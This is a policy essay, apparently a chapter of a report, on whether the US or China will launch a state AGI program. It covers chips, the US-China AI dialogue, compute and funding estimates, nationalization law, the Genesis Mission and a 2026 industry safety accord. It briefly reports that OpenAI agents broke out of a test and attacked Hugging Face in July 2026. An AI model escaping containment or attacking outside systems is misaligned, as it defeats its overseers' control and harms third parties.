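In China, the people who talk most plainly about AGI are businesspeople. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that it was held back by a shortage of advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the final aim was artificial superintelligence. Wu's words do not prove that Beijing has a superintelligence program, just as the same words from Sam Altman would not prove that Washington has one.

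But the Chinese state has far more power over its companies than the American state does. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before it was due. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received a seat on its board. Companies must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. Officials have mostly used these powers to control what people can read and how powerful businessmen become. The party could also use them to take over AI research quickly, which is a reason to worry, but they are not evidence that a Chinese program has started.

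Chinese companies have also published the weights of many of their leading models, so anyone can download them. Xi encouraged this at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and said that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large developing economies. A government seeking a decisive lead would not normally encourage its companies to give their best work to everyone, including the US military. It might do so for a while if it were behind, since free models win users abroad and make it harder for American companies to charge for theirs. The policy therefore fits a country competing for markets better than one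 trying to build a secret weapon, though Beijing could reverse it quickly.

Chinese scientists have also warned about the dangers of AI. In 2024 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, co-wrote an article in *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio about the extreme risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. Yao's standing in Beijing makes it likely that officials have heard the argument, but it is much harder to say whether it has changed their plans.

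### What the chips suggest

A state in a hurry to build superintelligence would want as many advanced chips as it could get. The United States has allowed China to buy the H200, a chip from Nvidia's second tier, under license. On November 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for it because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reports that Nvidia had announced on November 17 that it no longer shipped this family of chips to China under license.

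Taken at face value, the few orders are among the best evidence against a Chinese sprint. American firms control roughly seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so a government that expected superintelligence to decide everything by 2028 would be unlikely to turn down good chips to help its own manufacturers. But Bessent had an interest in presenting the export controls as a success. Chinese firms also have other sources. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on November 16 partly because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in data centers abroad. And a government planning a program for the 2030s would sensibly want chips that Washington could not cut off, as the Soviet Union wanted its own uranium. The few orders are therefore evidence against a short race, but they are little evidence either way about a long one.

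American controls may themselves affect Chinese plans. Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. Those commentators also believed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was winning. Some Americans are likewise sure that China is afraid.

### Two readings from people who study China

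Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, argue that China is a serious rival even without a crash program. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that takes a hard line on China, so they have no wish to play down the threat. They think the original Manhattan Project succeeded because the United States had spent decades supporting basic science and attracting foreign scientists, and that Americans who want a version for AI have misread it. They say China has learned this lesson and is investing steadily in talent and research. If they are right, the United States does have a rival, but a rushed state program would be a poor response.

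Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and calls the race toward decisive advantage a fiction. Public evidence up to late 2026 partly supports him. The Chinese government has not announced a program to build superintelligence, and its published targets concern the use of AI. There is less support for the idea that China is not racing at all. Its companies are clearly competing with American ones to build the most capable models, and Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, says the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. An army can do that with AI it buys, as the American army does.

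The other reading depends on what Chinese leaders would do if they became convinced that superintelligence would be decisive. Aschenbrenner expects that they would mount an enormous effort, and the party's past mobilizations and control over firms make that believable. Current budgets can't refute this claim because it is about the future.

Americans have offered much thinner evidence that a program already exists. The Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman warned about in 2017 has not come to light in the nine years since.

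### The AI dialogue of 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Specialists consulted afterward for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising such channels were. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

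ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and now calls all AI "super intelligence". He wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term too, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected "the US side's wording".

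The disagreement over a word matters because it could lead one country to believe mistakenly that the other has a crash program. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", by which he meant AI in general. If Xi had said the same of China, many people in Washington would have taken it as proof of a crash program. Chinese analysts who don't allow for Trump's vocabulary could conclude that the United States already has one.

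Officials from the two countries' trade teams run the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said that it came under the trade talks, that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent would lead it, and that they had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement may only reflect which officials were on good terms, but it puts tariff negotiators in charge, and they would not normally know much about a secret weapons program on either side.

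Bessent suggested that later sessions might discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. On November 10 Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

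The second session was due in November, and Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. When Trump and Xi met there on November 19, Xi said the countries should work together to guard against the dangers of AI and ensure it always stayed under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, while the Americans had published no account by the next day, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. It is not clear whether the presidents' conversation counted as the second session.

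Bessent then told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that neither government had put this in writing. Even a written promise would have limited only how armies use AI, leaving both countries free to build whatever they liked. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

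All this is modest evidence about Chinese intentions. A government close to a decisive breakthrough would probably prefer less attention to the subject, but it could also hold polite talks to calm the other side. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it on a vast scale. Zhu Feng, head of the school of international studies at Nanjing University, told reporters in Shenzhen that the summit would not change America's basic decision to compete with China. The chip rules that Washington had issued three days earlier support his view. If Chinese officials agree with him, the dialogue has done little to convince them that the United States will show restraint.

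### Telling a state program from industrial policy

Much of what alarms people about China would happen whether or not it had a state AGI program. Big data centers, subsidies, speeches about leading the world and a Communist Party presence inside companies all fit ordinary industrial policy. Belfield suggests more useful signs: leading researchers who stop publishing, unexplained concentrations of computing power, and government spending on particular projects.

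Suppose an American analyst puts the chance of a secret Chinese program at 20 percent. She then learns that all the leading Chinese companies have stopped releasing the weights of their best models. She thinks this would happen 70 percent of the time if there were a program, and only 10 percent of the time if there were none. Her estimate should rise to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 64 percent.

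American companies also keep their best weights secret, mostly to sell access to them. If an analyst thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Chinese companies would stop releasing their weights for the same reason, her estimate that China is building should rise only to 30 percent. In Katzke and Futerman's example, building became the safer choice once China was more than 10 percent likely to build, so she would recommend building whether her estimate was 20, 30 or 64 percent. A government with a threshold that low would benefit most from evidence that could bring the estimate below it.

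The best signs of a Chinese state program are actions that a company would not take for profit. DeepSeek and Alibaba are competitors, so commercial secrecy would not explain why their senior researchers disappeared from conferences in the same few months and turned up at one guarded site. It also would not explain why the companies handed their chips to a single director, or turned away paying customers because the state had taken the computers needed to serve them. Chinese officials might announce none of this, but thousands of employees, suppliers and customers would notice.

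Travel restrictions on researchers are harder to interpret. In 2025 journalists reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports, which suggests the authorities consider their knowledge valuable. But China already limits foreign travel for many officials and managers of state firms, and a government that only feared American recruiters would also restrict researchers' travel.

Analysts would also need to watch which chips China buys. If China suddenly began buying foreign chips of any quality, after years of favoring Huawei and other domestic makers, that would suggest Beijing cared more about the next two years than about self-sufficiency. American export controls make this shift harder to see, because Chinese firms that cannot buy chips openly will buy or rent them in ways that are hard to count.

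## Whether a state has the money, the computing power and the legal authority

A government that believes it has a rival still needs money for a program, chips to run it and some legal authority over the companies that own the chips. With AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, private investment came before state funding and already far exceeds what a program on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost.

### Who has the money

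At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP. American GDP was running at $31.1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*, a series in the Federal Reserve's FRED database, and 0.4 percent of that is $124 billion. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), GDP was growing at an annual rate of 6.2 percent, before adjusting for inflation. If it rose by about 6 percent over the whole year, it is now near $33 trillion, and 0.4 percent of that would be about $132 billion.

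*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the spending plans that four technology companies gave investors in October 2026. The table compares these plans with $132 billion.

| Company | Planned investment in 2026 | Multiple of $132 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 1.7 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | 1.5–1.6 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 1.3 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 1.0–1.1 |
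| All four | $720–740 billion | 5.5–5.6 |

Each of these companies plans to invest more in one year than the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year, scaled to the size of today's economy. Together they spent over $210 billion between July and September, or about one such peak year's spending every two months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, for a total of up to $828 billion. The whole American defense budget is roughly $1 trillion.

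The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' spending on AI in the United States, because Amazon also builds warehouses, some of the data centers are abroad, and many of the data centers run ordinary websites. Even if only a quarter of the four companies' investment went to AI in the United States, that would be about $180 billion.

A government could therefore afford a Manhattan-sized program, which would cost about 13 percent of the defense budget. It could not easily replace the industry, since that would take nearly three-quarters of the same budget. In practice, it can either add public money to what companies already spend or take charge of what that spending has built.

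The private money may not last. In the third quarter, four of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez counts, all but Microsoft, invested more than their operations brought in. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta is considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). If investors stopped funding these companies, Washington would be one of the few buyers left with enough money, and public ownership of the kind that Schneier and Sanders propose for OpenAI and Anthropic would become more likely.

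### How large a training run the state could mount

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimated in July 2025 that a national project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and their total is the usual measure of a training run's size. Such a run would use about 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4, and 500 times that of the largest run known at the time.

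One of its two methods starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. It assumes that 80 percent buys hardware, that a dollar's worth of chips performs 22 billion operations a second, and that this improves by 30 percent a year. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips reach 40 percent of their top speed, and a final factor of 2 allows for less precise arithmetic, which is faster:

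0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹.

Epoch AI's budget is generous because it is based on the 0.8 percent of GDP that all of NASA received at its peak. The Congressional Research Service put the Apollo program alone at 0.4 percent, the same as the Manhattan Project. At 0.4 percent, the formula gives 6 × 10²⁸ operations, still almost 3,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

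The other method projects Nvidia's sales and assumes that the project gets most of the AI chips in the country. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that 27 million such chips in one place would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. It thinks the government could find this power because utilities already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027, and an emergency law could give the project priority access to them. The estimate looks too low, because Epoch AI seems to assume that chips working at 40 percent of their top speed draw only 40 percent of their full power. Chips in training usually draw much more than that while they wait for data. At full power the site would need about 18 gigawatts, more than the planned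 gas plants could supply. The project could instead spread the run over several sites, with some loss of efficiency. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* considered sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, with runs of up to 3 × 10²⁹ operations that could last as long as nine months.

Epoch AI expected American buyers to spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware. If even half of the four companies' 2026 investment goes to such hardware in the United States, they will spend about $365 billion that year, so the chips for a run of this size may exist sooner than Epoch AI expected. But nobody has pooled those chips, and a project that began in 2027 would have one year to do what Epoch AI's estimate spread over three.

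Pooling the country's computing power would also gain less time than one might expect from the figure of 10,000. Epoch AI calculates that it would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have. Computation in the biggest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would gain roughly one year. A government that believes a one-year lead would be decisive might want it badly. A government that doesn't believe this could leave the companies alone and get the same model a year later.

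Epoch AI lists a war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the advanced chips, among the things that could derail the plan. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects an emergency to bring the program about, because a war with China would give a president the strongest reason to take over the laboratories but would also cut off the supply of new chips.

### Whether the remaining steps are known engineering

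Money and chips help only if researchers know how to use them. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) illustrates this with nuclear physics. If the United States had devoted 40 percent of its GDP to military uses of the atom in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to work on. By 1942, physicists had divided the task into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that separate teams could work on at the same time.

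Levin and Maas call this later stage the "runway". A field reaches it once the main theoretical discoveries have been made and a huge increase in resources could finish the job within several years. They saw three possibilities for AGI. The field had not reached the runway, it was already there without most people noticing, or there would be no runway because AGI would come from a single unexpected discovery. In the last case a state program would be useless, because spending cannot produce an unexpected discovery on demand. In 2020, they thought the first possibility was the most likely.

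The six suggested signs to watch point in different directions in 2026. The clearest is whether progress depends more on capital than on the insights of a few scientists, and the companies' budgets leave little doubt that it does. Another is whether researchers can try several approaches side by side. The Manhattan Project did so by producing both uranium and plutonium because it was unsure which would work, and today's rival laboratories do so without coordination. A merger that put every team on one design would lose this advantage.

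Quick feedback is a third sign, but the evidence for it is weaker. Developers can test ideas on small models within days, but they learn the results of a giant run only after months. Epoch AI warns that trial runs cannot be sped up much, and notes that GPT-4.5 took longer and far more work than expected.

Levin and Maas also wanted researchers to be able to predict how results improve with more data and computation, and to have a list of smaller problems whose solutions would add up to AGI. Companies can predict fairly well how a model's score on its training task will improve, but not how large a model would have to be to match people at nearly all intellectual work. Similarly, a president could use Epoch AI's figure to judge how big a model the country could train by a certain date, but not whether that model would be AGI.

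The last sign Levin and Maas propose is how people with inside knowledge behave. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and they reasoned that rich companies would be investing far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was close. By that test, we have reached the runway. But the companies are also building for customers they already have. Business Standard reports that Google's quarterly cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and Google says it has more demand than its data centers can meet. A company in that position might build quickly even if it expected no AGI at all.

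The signs suggest that making models more capable has become largely a matter of engineering, though nobody can say how much engineering separates them from AGI. Methods for keeping such a system under control are less developed. The physicists at Los Alamos needed a bomb that would explode when someone set it off. A superintelligence project would also need its system to follow instructions in situations its designers had not foreseen, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 are evidence that companies cannot yet ensure this even for much weaker systems. A government's spending could therefore produce a powerful model well before a safe one.

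A state could also misjudge where the field stands. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993, and Levin and Maas think it wrongly believed the field had reached the runway. Even a state that judged the field correctly would have little idea what the project would cost. The Army's original estimate for the atomic bomb was about $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the final cost was fifteen times that.

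Levin and Maas did not foresee that companies might scale up first. They defined a crash program as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". If Amazon's investment this year is taken as the existing project, ten times as much would be $2.2 trillion, or nearly 7 percent of GDP. No American government has spent that much on a single technology. A state program today could not offer the leap in resources that made the Manhattan Project worth having, though it could offer control over resources that already exist.

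### What the law already allows

The first law officials turn to is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make a company fill government orders before anyone else's and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities for national defense. Epoch AI counts over 100 uses of the act during the Covid pandemic. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard writes that the government has steered medical supplies and strategic minerals mostly by making the work profitable. He adds that AI laboratories increasingly resemble heavy industry, with their own land, gas turbines and grid connections. This suggests that a president could use the act to get a large block of computing time, much as he could get turbines.

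The act is much weaker as a means of running a laboratory. Its regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, so officials probably could not order a model that no one has yet designed. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened Anthropic with the act in early 2026 and reportedly suggested that it would let him take the company's technology on any terms he liked, according to Claw Times, which summarizes an article in The Atlantic. That power would go far beyond the government's right to have its orders filled first. Epoch AI likewise assumes that the government could requisition power plants under the act, but Congress let the act's requisition powers lapse in 1953. The remaining powers would probably let officials direct electricity to a project without taking the plant.

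A president cannot seize a company just because he thinks the country needs it. Harry Truman tried this with the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6 to 3, because Congress had not given him the power. Steel was essential to the war, so a court might not accept AI's importance as grounds for a seizure either.

Contracts avoid this problem, and they also let the government classify the work it pays for. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so an official cannot simply declare secret the weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers. In 1946 Congress restricted information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever discovers it, but it has passed no such law for AI.

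Export rules give officials more power over a private company. They can require a license before a company sends a controlled technology abroad, and explaining the technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export. If the government controlled advanced training methods in this way, a laboratory might have to move some of its best foreign researchers to other work while it waited for licenses, though it could still decide for itself what to train.

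The government can influence a company by owning shares in it. In 2025 it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel without asking for a seat on the board. In the Council on Foreign Relations' recorded discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby argued that the main effect of a stake would be to convince the market that the government was on Sam Altman's side and would see that OpenAI got contracts. He also claimed that OpenAI needed the help because it had actually raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last funding round. If he is right, the company would gain at least as much as the state. A small stake would be a poor way to take command of AGI research, although the government could ask for special shares with a veto, as it did when it approved the sale of U.S. Steel to a Japanese company.

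Researchers at Convergence Analysis, an AI-policy research group, expected officials to combine such tools. Their paper *Soft Nationalization* (2024) lists thirteen sets of measures covering oversight and management, limits on research and customers, security, and ownership. Each set ranges from ordinary regulation to near-total control. They predicted that US officials would take stronger measures as their fears grew and would turn to full nationalization only as a last resort. One hypothetical case begins in 2027, when China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions. Another begins in 2029 with news of a Chinese breakthrough.

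A reader replied that this treats AI like a normal technology, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would overcome the legal and economic obstacles. The researchers answered that ownership and control are separate, and that Washington could get the control it wanted over weapons, hacking and exports without taking on civilian products. A frightened government probably could overcome the obstacles, but the researchers make the stronger case that it would need only control, not ownership, at least until it concludes that no company should be training the most powerful models at all.

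### What would take an act of Congress

Congress could remove most of these limits. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government was the sole owner of the country's fissionable material until 1964. A similar law for AI could forbid private training runs above a certain size, or put them all under one federal director. Congress would also have to approve the funding.

The Constitution would still require the government to pay a fair price for property it took. In 1946 this cost little, because the government already owned the bomb plants. Convergence Analysis noted in 2024 that Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and Nvidia about $3 trillion. Buying Nvidia at that price would cost as much as 23 years of a Manhattan-sized program at peak spending. Taking only the AI laboratories would be cheaper, but those at Google and Meta are so closely integrated with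 the rest of the company that it would be hard to decide what the purchase should include.

Strict regulation is tempting because it might cost the government nothing, but companies could sue, arguing that such severe rules amount to taking their property. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an online legal overview, explains that courts would weigh the economic damage, the investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. It suggests that limits on computing power or forced sharing of models might give companies a claim if they destroyed the business. Owners usually lose such cases, though, and a judge would hesitate to treat a rule against dangerous weapons as a taking that requires compensation.

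Foreign shareholders have the same right to compensation as Americans. Gulf state funds have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a president who wiped out their holdings would offend governments whose money and electricity American AI companies want. But the diplomatic damage would hardly deter a president who thought the country's survival was at stake.

### Staff and customers

A government can take over a laboratory and its chips, but the researchers can resign, which *The Nationalization of AI Labs* treats as a weakness of any outright seizure. According to Convergence Analysis, much of their pay is in shares. A takeover that made the shares worthless would remove a main reason to stay just as the government began to demand background checks and a move to a guarded site. Many researchers are also foreign citizens, who may not get clearance, though this is partly the government's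 choice, since the Manhattan Project cleared refugees from enemy countries, including Enrico Fermi. The war also gave scientists a reason to join that project. Without a war, the government would have to match private salaries, which would be easier through a contractor than on the civil-service pay scale.

The need to serve customers limits what the state can do with the chips. Suppose a president wanted the run that Epoch AI describes, which would use the equivalent of 27 million H100s for 100 days. At $2 an hour for each, roughly what cloud companies charged in 2025, the rent would be about $130 billion, a share of GDP similar to what the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. Washington could afford that. But the hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on those chips would lose them for more than three months, and the cloud companies would have lost customers by the time they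 got the chips back. The order would probably also raise the price of the remaining capacity. Careful officials would be more likely to take a tenth of the chips for longer, or to build new sites and let the laboratories run them.

### Impossible, unnecessary or different in form

A state program is still possible. A president could rent or requisition computing time, and Congress could pass a law giving him the rest of what he needs. But in peacetime he cannot decide a private laboratory's research on his own authority. A centralized program therefore needs either the companies' consent or a vote in Congress, and the companies and Congress could both refuse. This counts against calling the program inevitable in the strongest sense, though Congress can act quickly when its members are frightened.

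The program is unnecessary for funding AGI as long as investors are willing to pay for it, but it would bring AGI about a year sooner, minus any time lost to merger delays and resignations. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that total state control would depend on how each government perceives the risks and on leaps in AI. This is consistent with the financial and legal situation, which gives officials little reason to take over a laboratory today but would not stop them for long if they became convinced that a private company was about to have a decisive weapon.

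A state program would differ in form from the Manhattan Project in any case, because the data centers already exist and are fully booked by customers. The most likely program would use some of the companies' chips and a few hundred of their researchers under a negotiated contract, while investors kept funding most of the industry. Unless a federal director set the research goal, this arrangement would be a very large defense contract rather than a state program.

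## What governments had done by late 2026, compared with the forecast

By early December 2026, no government had announced a state program to build AGI. The United States had become much more involved with AI in other ways since Aschenbrenner published his forecast. It was funding AI research in the sciences, had tried to punish one AI company for limiting military use of its models, and had persuaded six companies to promise outside audits. Aschenbrenner allowed until 2028 for most of his predictions, so it is too early to call them wrong. But some of the events he expected have already happened, and we can compare how officials responded with how he thought they would.

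### What the commission asked for in 2024

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the top recommendation of 32 in the commission's annual report of November 19, 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2024) described the goal as AI that surpasses anything China has created.

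The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and added that they would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is closer to superintelligence, so a program that built a system equal to a good engineer would still be far from meeting the definition.

The commission's detailed requests were milder than its headline recommendation. It wanted Congress to authorize and fund broad, multiyear contracts between the executive branch and the leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act system, so that suppliers would fill those orders first. Neither request would have required the companies to merge, give up their own research plans or move anyone to a guarded site. Granting both would have made the government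 an enormous customer, but it would have created a state program only if an official had also taken charge of the research.

Critics said the commission had very little evidence that China was racing to AGI. The commission can only advise, and Congress did not create the program. The recommendation is good evidence that the phrase "Manhattan Project for AGI" had become respectable in Washington by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence that the people using it wanted what Aschenbrenner had described.

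### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Genesis Mission

In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People took the comparison more seriously than they might have from another official because his department inherited the original project's laboratories. That November the administration launched the Genesis Mission, which the department leads. Federal officials have compared the mission to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*.

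The Genesis Mission is a program to use AI in science. Its organizers want to combine AI with supercomputers and quantum computers on a national platform, and to double what the country gets from its research budget. In early 2026 the Energy Department offered $293 million to teams working on 26 scientific and technical challenges. A small team could expect $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*.

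On July 22 the Department of Energy chose 278 Genesis Mission projects from applications from all 50 states, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). In October it added 12 larger projects and six smaller ones, bringing the first year's total to 297, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

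The 12 larger projects share $159 million, or about $13 million each, and ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes their aims. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer model of a fusion device. A team led by the University of California, Irvine will map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy, and another at the University of Illinois will look for ways to extract rare-earth elements from American sources. Fermilab, a physics laboratory, hopes to design chips for extreme cold and radiation in minutes instead of months. Other teams will work on RNA, enzymes, particle physics and particle accelerator operations.

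None of these projects is an attempt to build AGI. Darío Gil, the official in charge of the mission, complained to FedScoop that people overlook its purpose, which is "AI for something — for science, for engineering." The Department of Energy has also released open-weight AI models for scientists to share, according to its news page. A government would be unlikely to start by publishing model weights if it thought it was building a decisive weapon.

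The Genesis Mission is also far too small to match the Manhattan Project. Twenty federal agencies have joined it and together committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Even if spent in one year, that would be less than 4 percent of the $132 billion that a program on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost today. Companies own most of the computing power for advanced AI, and several have promised the mission $2.4 billion worth of it, according to a column in Townhall. That is almost half as much as the agencies have committed.

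The mission could still make a later AGI program easier to start. Its organizers are building supercomputers, and its first industrial partners included Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and 20 other technology companies. The national laboratories already have guards and cleared staff. The Pentagon expected to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, and the agencies have added a challenge on using AI agents to help design weapons components. A president who wanted a state program could begin with these people and sites, but would still need the chips, the leading researchers and a different goal, none of which the mission's staff could supply.

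### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came closest to taking control of an AI company in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the limits Anthropic had set on military use of its models. The dispute became serious in late February 2026. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but the government stopped buying from Anthropic instead.

Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which had effects well beyond the military. An Energy Department spokesperson told FedScoop in March that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's products. Anthropic had been among the first companies to join the Genesis Mission, but by then the mission's list of partners did not include it.

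Anthropic sued, and courts ruled against the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. By September relations had recovered enough for the company to sign an accord at the White House with OpenAI, Google and others. It covers how companies control their own models, so it did not settle whether a supplier may tell the military how to use what it buys.

Aschenbrenner has reason to find the episode encouraging, because officials quickly turned to severe measures and plainly disliked the idea of a private company deciding what the armed forces could do with AI. But a government that believed Anthropic's models would decide the next war would have tried to get hold of them. This one told its own agencies to stop using them, which it could do because competing models were available.

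Altman's remark in March that a government AGI project might be better matters because the merger Aschenbrenner forecast needs at least the nominal consent of the laboratories. If the head of OpenAI is open to the idea, the companies may resist it less than their investors would like. But the remark did not commit Altman to anything, and under the partnership he proposed, his company would keep its customers and its shares. He has also wanted public money for OpenAI since at least 2017, which may partly explain his enthusiasm for government.

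Opponents of state control evidently thought the idea was gaining ground. In June Adam Thierer published *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. He argued that every major technological revolution brings calls for the government to manage or even own the new technology, always for the same reasons, such as safety, security and jobs. His argument is a fair warning against treating today's calls as unusual, but it doesn't show that the earlier calls were wrong. Some of them succeeded, as with nuclear materials in 1946.

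### The accord of September 29

An executive order in June 2026 provided for voluntary government reviews of new models before release. A month later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and people inside the industry began asking for stronger measures. Over 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed an open letter urging companies to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then published an essay calling for slower gains in capability, and the heads of several rival companies supported him within days.

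On September 29, Trump hosted Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House, where they signed an accord. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the promises legally binding.

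The companies had done little of this by December. They agreed on dates at a December 3 meeting with members of the administration, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce how it will stop its models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards should be in place, and the companies will "aim" for a committee of independent board members to have met. The Townhall column had assumed in November that outside evaluators were already working inside the laboratories, but the December timetable suggests that the auditors, at least, were not.

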